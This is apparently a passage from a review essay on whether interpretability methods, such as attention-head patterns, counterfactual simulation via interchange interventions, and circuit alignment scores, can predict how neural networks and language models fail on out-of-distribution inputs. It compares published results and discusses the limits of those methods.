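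They suggest that a useless or harmful head could still be informative because sign-matching heads may be side effects of learning the nesting rule. A network that has learned to calculate depth has this information in its representations, so other heads may come to reflect it whether or not that helps. The heads would then indicate that the network has learned the rule, even if they don't help apply it. The alternative they consider is that the heads work properly on ID strings and malfunction on OOD ones. The first-bracket rule seems to be left over from early training, but they reject this explanation for the sign-matching pattern because the pattern became more common with weight decay.

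However, a correlation without a known cause may fail in a new population. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the general case against judging interpretability purely by practical success. They distinguish evidence that two things go together, evidence that changing one changes the other, and evidence about what would have happened in a particular case. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Li and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they claim only that the heads predict the rule.

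Joshi and colleagues' argument about prediction is harder to answer. They argue that success on one set of data supports a forecast for other data only if it rules out internal mechanisms that would do equally well on the first set but fail on the second. The bracket correlation does not rule out that another optimizer or another mix of strings would produce depth-tracking heads in networks that only count. Similar mismatches occurred in the question-formation results, where 14 of the 59 models with the relevant head did not mostly follow the hierarchical rule.

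The test on unseen settings partly addresses this objection, because the correlation held when depth and weight decay changed. But all the bracket networks learned from the same strings with the same learning rate. Causal evidence doesn't guarantee a reliable forecast either. An ablation's effect on ID strings revealed little about its effect on OOD strings, and a forecaster has only ID strings.

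Forecasters most need to know why training tends to produce the heads and the rule together, and they can't learn this by ablating a finished network. A better experiment would discourage depth-tracking attention during training and test whether fewer networks learn the nesting rule. Wen and colleagues did something similar with another attention property, called balance, which requires that a matching pair of brackets have no effect on later predictions. More balanced networks generalised better, and training networks to be more balanced improved their performance on longer strings.

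Lee and colleagues agree that predictions are the best test of an interpretation, but they rate attention as failing on predictability, falsifiability and reproducibility. The results on unseen settings are evidence against such a general verdict on predictability, at least for small networks and a well-understood task.

### Small networks and known rules

The bracket networks have between 53,000 and 153,000 weights, far fewer than a language model in everyday use. Li and colleagues expect individual heads to matter less in larger models, and random variation to have less effect on which rule a model learns. They found the correlation by training hundreds of networks, and few developers could afford to train that many large models.

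Synthetic tasks make the search much easier too. Li and colleagues knew both rules in advance, so they knew to look for violations. Someone who knows the rules could also just check whether the network accepts "())(()", which would be quicker and more reliable than inspecting its attention. A forecast from ID data becomes valuable when nobody can produce the test inputs, as with images from a scanner that doesn't exist yet, but people are also less likely to know the candidate rules in such cases.

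Evidence from large language models is mixed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026). Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Huang, Tao and colleagues had more success predicting whether a model's answers would be correct, using features with a distinctive causal role (*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, 2025).

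## Circuit-level explanations as forecasts

Huang and colleagues show that research on circuits can sometimes provide signals that predict failure in deployment, although Chou and colleagues say it often doesn't. Huang and colleagues first find the computation behind a language model's correct answers to in-distribution (ID) prompts. For each new prompt, they check whether the model still performs that computation, and if it doesn't, they predict that its answer is wrong. Because they make a prediction for each answer, they need the new prompts, which a marker doesn't require, but they don't need the correct answers.

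### Swapping part of a computation

One of their tasks asks Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, whether an item's price lies within a given range. A simple algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers yes only if both are true. Earlier research had proposed that language models follow this algorithm, but someone still has to find where in the network the results of the two checks are.

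An interchange intervention tests a proposed location. Researchers run the model on two prompts and copy part of the representation from one run into the other. Here they copy the part that supposedly holds the result of the upper check:

| Run | Above lower bound? | Below upper bound? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt: $5 to $10, item costs $12 | Yes | No | No |
| Second prompt: $15 to $20, item costs $17 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
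| First prompt, with the upper check copied from the second | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the location is right, the model should now answer that $12 lies between $5 and $10. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the answer the algorithm implies.

The result of a check needn't sit in a single unit. It may lie along a direction that combines many units, so the swap replaces only the part of the representation along that direction. For a direction **q** of length 1,

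**r**_new = **r**_first + (**q**·**r**_second − **q**·**r**_first) **q**

Suppose a layer has two units and **q** is (0.6, 0.8). If the first prompt gives (5, 0) and the second gives (0, 5), their values along **q** are 3 and 4. The swap therefore adds 1 × (0.6, 0.8) to the first representation, which changes it to (5.6, 0.8) and leaves its component perpendicular to **q** unchanged.

Distributed alignment search finds the directions automatically. It performs swaps on many pairs of prompts and adjusts the directions, without changing the model's weights, until the model's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs, all made from prompts that the model answers correctly. In the price task, the best locations for the lower check were in layers 8 to 10, and the best for the upper check were in layers 11 and 12.

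### Checking a new answer

Their main forecasting method, counterfactual simulation, uses the same swaps on new prompts:

1. Record the model's answer to the new prompt and work out what it implies about each check. A "yes" implies that both checks came out true.
2. Copy the result of one check from the new run into the run of an ID prompt that the model answers correctly.
3. See whether the answer to the ID prompt changes as the algorithm implies.
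4. Repeat with other ID prompts and average the results.

If the new prompt gives its prices in another currency and the model answers "yes", copying its upper check into the $12 prompt should change the $12 prompt's answer to "yes". If this works with nearly all the ID prompts, the model probably reached its answer in the usual way, but if it works with only half, the model may have reached it another way. Averaging over many ID prompts matters because the rest of the representation also affects the answer.

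The method tests whether an answer is consistent with the model's internal state, not whether it is correct. A model that has learned the wrong country for a city could carry that error through every swap and get a high score. The method still separated right from wrong answers well on a task that asks for a city's country, so most of the errors there must have come with unstable internal results.

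Value probing takes less compute because it needs no swaps once the location is known. Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier to read the value of a check from its location, and use the classifier's confidence score as the forecast. A representation halfway between "true" and "false" gets a low score. They also expect low scores for representations far outside the usual range, but a linear classifier doesn't guarantee this. If the two values normally lie at −2 and +2, a representation at +10 would get a higher score than one at +2.

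### Results on five tasks

The other four tasks are finding the name that appears only once in a sentence (IOI), naming a city's country (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU), and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. "Confidence" is the average log-probability that the model gives to the first words of its answer. The ordinary probe is a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained on examples of right and wrong answers. These are the AUROCs on ID prompts:

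| Task | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.888 |
| Unrepeated name | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| City's country | 0.796 | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.603 |
| Multiple choice | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Harry Potter | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.774 |

On in-distribution prompts, the ordinary probe beats counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks, so there is little reason to prefer simulation there. Huang and colleagues then changed details of the prompts that shouldn't affect the answer, choosing changes that made the model less accurate. They tried ten such shifts, seven of which are in the table. Confidence has four versions, which differ in the words they count and in a scaling factor, and the table shows the best version for each shift.

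| Shift | Confidence (best of four) | Ordinary probe | Probe at the causal location | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range: another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Unrepeated name: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| City's country: prompt in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| City's country: examples all from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
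| Multiple choice: a distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods, which appears to mean about 0.14 in AUROC. Choosing the best version of confidence for each shift also favors confidence, because a forecaster couldn't know in advance which version to choose. For example, one version scored 0.931 on the longer Harry Potter passages but 0.491 on the reworded question.

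Some of the improvement comes from the probe's location alone. Across all ten shifts, the ordinary probe averages 0.71, and a probe trained the same way at the causal location averages 0.78. For multiple choice and Harry Potter, the causal location is the last token, so the whole difference comes from the other three tasks.

The city task also shows the effect of a worsening shift. Huang and colleagues took both worked examples in the prompt from a single country. The model was right 89% of the time with Vietnamese examples and 72% with Surinamese ones. The standard version of confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.69, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

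As with the robot monitor, a good AUROC can still come with many false alarms. On the longer Harry Potter passages, the model is right 96% of the time. An AUROC of 0.86 roughly allows an alarm that catches 80% of the wrong answers and also flags 20% of the right ones. Only about one in seven of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

### What the method needs in advance

Someone has to propose the algorithm first. As with the bracket rules, anyone who knows the algorithm can often test the model more directly. A short program could check the answers on the price and name tasks. For the Harry Potter task, Huang and colleagues labelled the answers partly by searching them for book titles and the author's name, and a developer could run that search on every answer.

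Multiple choice is the most realistic of the five tasks, because no short program can answer questions on both abstract algebra and international law. Huang and colleagues knew only that the model must pick a position in the list of options. Counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence on ID questions (0.785 against 0.810) and slightly better with the distracting option (0.810 against 0.770). This supports their view that partial knowledge is enough, but the gain is small compared with the gains on tasks where they knew the whole algorithm.

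The method also needs ID prompts with known answers, but the model can have answered them all correctly, which is an advantage over ordinary probes when errors are rare. Forecasts take a lot of computation, mainly because of the swaps. With 20 ID prompts, each forecast takes about 20 times as much computation as the answer itself. Huang and colleagues therefore did not run the method on a 70-billion-weight model, so most of their evidence comes from a model with 8 billion weights.

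A strong causal effect doesn't guarantee a useful forecast either. Locations with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally gave better forecasts, but some early layers had accuracies near 1 and still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model easily computes these early results whether or not its final answer is correct. They propose using forecasts as a second test when two locations do equally well on interchange interventions.

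### Predicting a failure from a mechanism

Knowing a mechanism can also suggest which inputs will cause failures before anyone has seen them. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so its input doesn't directly show how long a line is.

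Attention heads in the first two layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The running count lies along a curve in a six-dimensional part of the representation. Other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left, and later layers compare this estimate with the length of the next word. Replacing the count's representation with the average representation of a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

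Gurnee and colleagues then found that the counting heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, sometimes attend to the symbol "@@" instead in listings of code changes. This suggested that "@@" might also disrupt the count in ordinary prose. When the researchers inserted it into a sentence without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.

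They also tried 180 pairs of characters in the same two positions. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. A few, mainly pairs that look like code or delimiters, badly disrupted that prediction, and these tended to divert the heads' attention the most.

This warning is far more specific than any a marker could give, since it identifies the input and the heads responsible. But it comes mostly from one sentence, and 180 quick trials would also have found "@@" without any knowledge of the mechanism. Knowing the mechanism would be more useful for failures that depend on rare combinations of words, because nobody could try them all.

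### Paths and activations

Two other studies suggest that measuring how a network computes can reveal things that measuring its activations misses. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, examine the contributions of individual connections, where a contribution is the connection's weight times the activation it receives. They mark some contributions as significant, record how often each connection is significant for each class, and measure how much these frequencies differ between classes.

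They compared networks trained normally with networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which can only memorise. For InceptionV3, an image classifier, the average separation between ImageNet classes was:

| Measured from | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Normal labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant connections | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.365 |
| Output probabilities | 0.060 | 0.034 | 0.073 |
| Distances between activations | 13.6 | 29.6 | 15.7 |

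Only the first measure clearly singles out the normally trained network. The network that memorised shuffled labels scores best on distance between activations. A simpler path measure, which averaged the contributions over each class, also failed. The separation between significant connections fell from 0.365 to 0.064 on artistic versions of the ImageNet classes.

It is less clear that this measure describes paths. Under the published formula, a contribution is significant if its absolute value exceeds *n* times the sum of all *n* contributions to the same unit. If three contributions are 2, −1 and −4, their sum is −3 and the threshold is −9, so all three count. If they are 2, 1 and −1, the threshold is 6 and none count. If the code follows this formula, the measure mostly records whether each unit's total input is negative, which is a property of activations rather than paths.

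The result has limited use as a forecast. We can already identify a network that has memorised shuffled labels from its ordinary test accuracy, because it does no better than chance on new images. Khaitan and Banerjee trained such networks for only two architectures and did not test whether the separation predicts which of several normally trained networks has the highest OOD accuracy.

### A comparison on the same networks

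Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, did test predictions of OOD accuracy, and they compared circuits with activations on the same networks and shifts. Their circuit alignment score (CAS) requires training data from several sources, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons of the same classes. They extract a circuit for each class in each source and measure how similar the circuits are as graphs:

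CAS = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes

Suppose there are two classes, and across two sources the same-class similarities are 0.8 and 0.6 and the different-class similarities are 0.3 and 0.1. The CAS is the difference between the two means, 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. A low score can mean that a class's circuit changes from one source to another, or that different classes use similar circuits.

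Banerjee and colleagues calculated the score for 48 networks, covering four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularization. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy on a source left out of training:

| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-out data from the training sources | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
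| CKA (similarity of representations) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| ATC (confidence on unlabelled deployment data) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

These figures are impressive, especially because CAS predicts better than ID accuracy, which few markers have done. They are also evidence that activation measures have an inherent limitation. Two networks can produce identical penultimate-layer representations for every ID image by different routes, so no measure of those representations can distinguish them, even though they may behave differently on OOD images.

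The comparison isn't entirely fair to activation measures, though. Banerjee and colleagues calculated CKA from numerical summaries of the circuits rather than from the networks' activations. They also didn't test any measures of object manifolds, such as effective dimension or participation ratio, so the comparison doesn't show whether CAS beats the markers that Chou and colleagues recommend.

CAS may also partly reveal the training method, like the marker in the invented learning-rate example. Networks with ordinary training had low scores and low OOD accuracy, while networks trained with invariant risk minimization were high on both. The training method can't be the whole explanation, because the score also ranked architectures well within each method (correlations of 0.89 to 0.96). But someone could probably guess much of that ranking from the architectures, which range from a simple fully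 connected network to a vision transformer. Nobody has compared CAS with a guess based on the training settings, or tried it on networks that differ only in their seed.

The large advantage of invariant risk minimization is surprising because *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* found that ordinary training did as well as such methods. The origin of the accuracy figures is also unclear. The text describes training on three sources and testing on the fourth, but a footnote attributes the "true" accuracies to a benchmark's public repository. An independent replication would be more useful than another dataset.

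Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ranking by CAS approaches the true ranking as the number of training sources grows. The proof assumes that networks with higher OOD accuracy have a higher average CAS, so it does not establish the relationship a forecaster most needs to know about. With only one training source, the correlation was between about 0.39 and 0.52, so the method suits a hospital group with data from several sites better than a single hospital.

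*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces circuit scores for vision transformers; the scores use unlabelled deployment data. In the comparison by Banerjee and colleagues, one of these scores reached 0.98 on PACS and 0.70 on DomainNet, but it needs calibration data that cover out-of-distribution conditions.

### When several explanations fit

All these methods depend on having found the right circuit, and there may be more than one candidate. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tested two candidate algorithms using interchange intervention accuracy, the measure that Huang and colleagues use, and found perfect implementations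 of both in the same network, each in several places. Many parts of the network could also reproduce its answers perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the possible reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts behaviour or lets people control it. This works well for XOR because there are only four possible inputs, and all perfect explanations agree on them. Joshi and colleagues' objection applies to a deployed network, because two circuits that agree on every in-distribution input may give opposite forecasts for new inputs.

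Circuits found from correct answers may also leave out whatever causes the wrong ones. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that most of the circuits it tested reproduced a model's correct answers much better than its particular errors. This is a serious problem for predicting *what* a model will get wrong, but less so for counterfactual simulation, which only has to detect that the usual computation has broken down. In one case study, the errors the circuit failed to reproduce could be traced to specific computations it had left out, which suggests that better circuits are possible. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several scores for each circuit because a circuit can do well on one and badly on another.

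Sparse autoencoders, which were used to find the persona features in GPT-4o, let researchers search for mechanisms without first proposing an algorithm. But an autoencoder learns its dictionary from a sample of activations, so it may have no feature for something that first appears in deployment. Its features can also be hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens related to line breaks and couldn't tell them apart until they tested them on artificial text. They call the result of splitting a computation into so many pieces a "complexity tax".

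They still defend the approach because they made little progress when they first tried to understand line breaking with probes and swaps alone. They had been looking for the wrong quantities in the wrong places, and the features showed them what to look for. Describing the count as a single curve then made the explanation much simpler, but it took researchers a lot of time and worked because the quantity was easy to define, whereas a concept such as honesty has no obvious scale to arrange along a curve.

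### Choosing an approach

The approaches differ most in what a developer has to know beforehand and in how much the warning reveals:

| Approach | Knowledge needed | Networks needed | Main cost | Example of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension (Chou and colleagues) | ID class labels | Two to compare, many to validate the marker | A sample of activations | "This version will transfer worse" |
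| Depth-tracking heads (Li and colleagues) | The rules that fit the data | One, but hundreds to validate the pattern | Inspecting attention | "This network only counts brackets" |
| Circuit alignment (Banerjee and colleagues) | Class labels from several sources | A pool to rank | Extracting a circuit for each class and source | "This network will do worse, and it confuses dogs with horses" |
| Counterfactual simulation (Huang and colleagues) | At least part of the algorithm | One | Many extra runs per answer | "This answer is probably wrong" |
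| Full study of a mechanism (Gurnee and colleagues) | Little at first | One | Researchers' time | "'@@' will disrupt line breaks" |

A developer choosing among downloaded image classifiers usually has no algorithm to test, so a marker is the practical option. For a single large language model, counterfactual simulation is more practical than a marker because it needs only the model and some prompts with known answers.

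Circuit explanations should have their greatest advantage in repair. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) examined 193 failures of AI agents that store facts for later use. In 76 the agent never stored the fact, in 38 it later corrupted or overwrote it, and in 79 it had the fact but answered wrongly. A circuit-based diagnostic identified the faulty step better than four other methods, including a classifier trained on labelled failures. This can guide repair because each step calls for a different fix. However, the diagnosis came after the failures, so it did not forecast them.

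Markers can also guide repair. Harun and colleagues improved transfer by penalising compressed representations, without knowing what any component did. Knowing the mechanism doesn't always lead to the best fix. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) returned to line breaking and trained one version of a model on the task and a second to arrange its character counts along an ideal helix. The second version's counts matched the intended shape better, but its line breaks were off by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 for the first.
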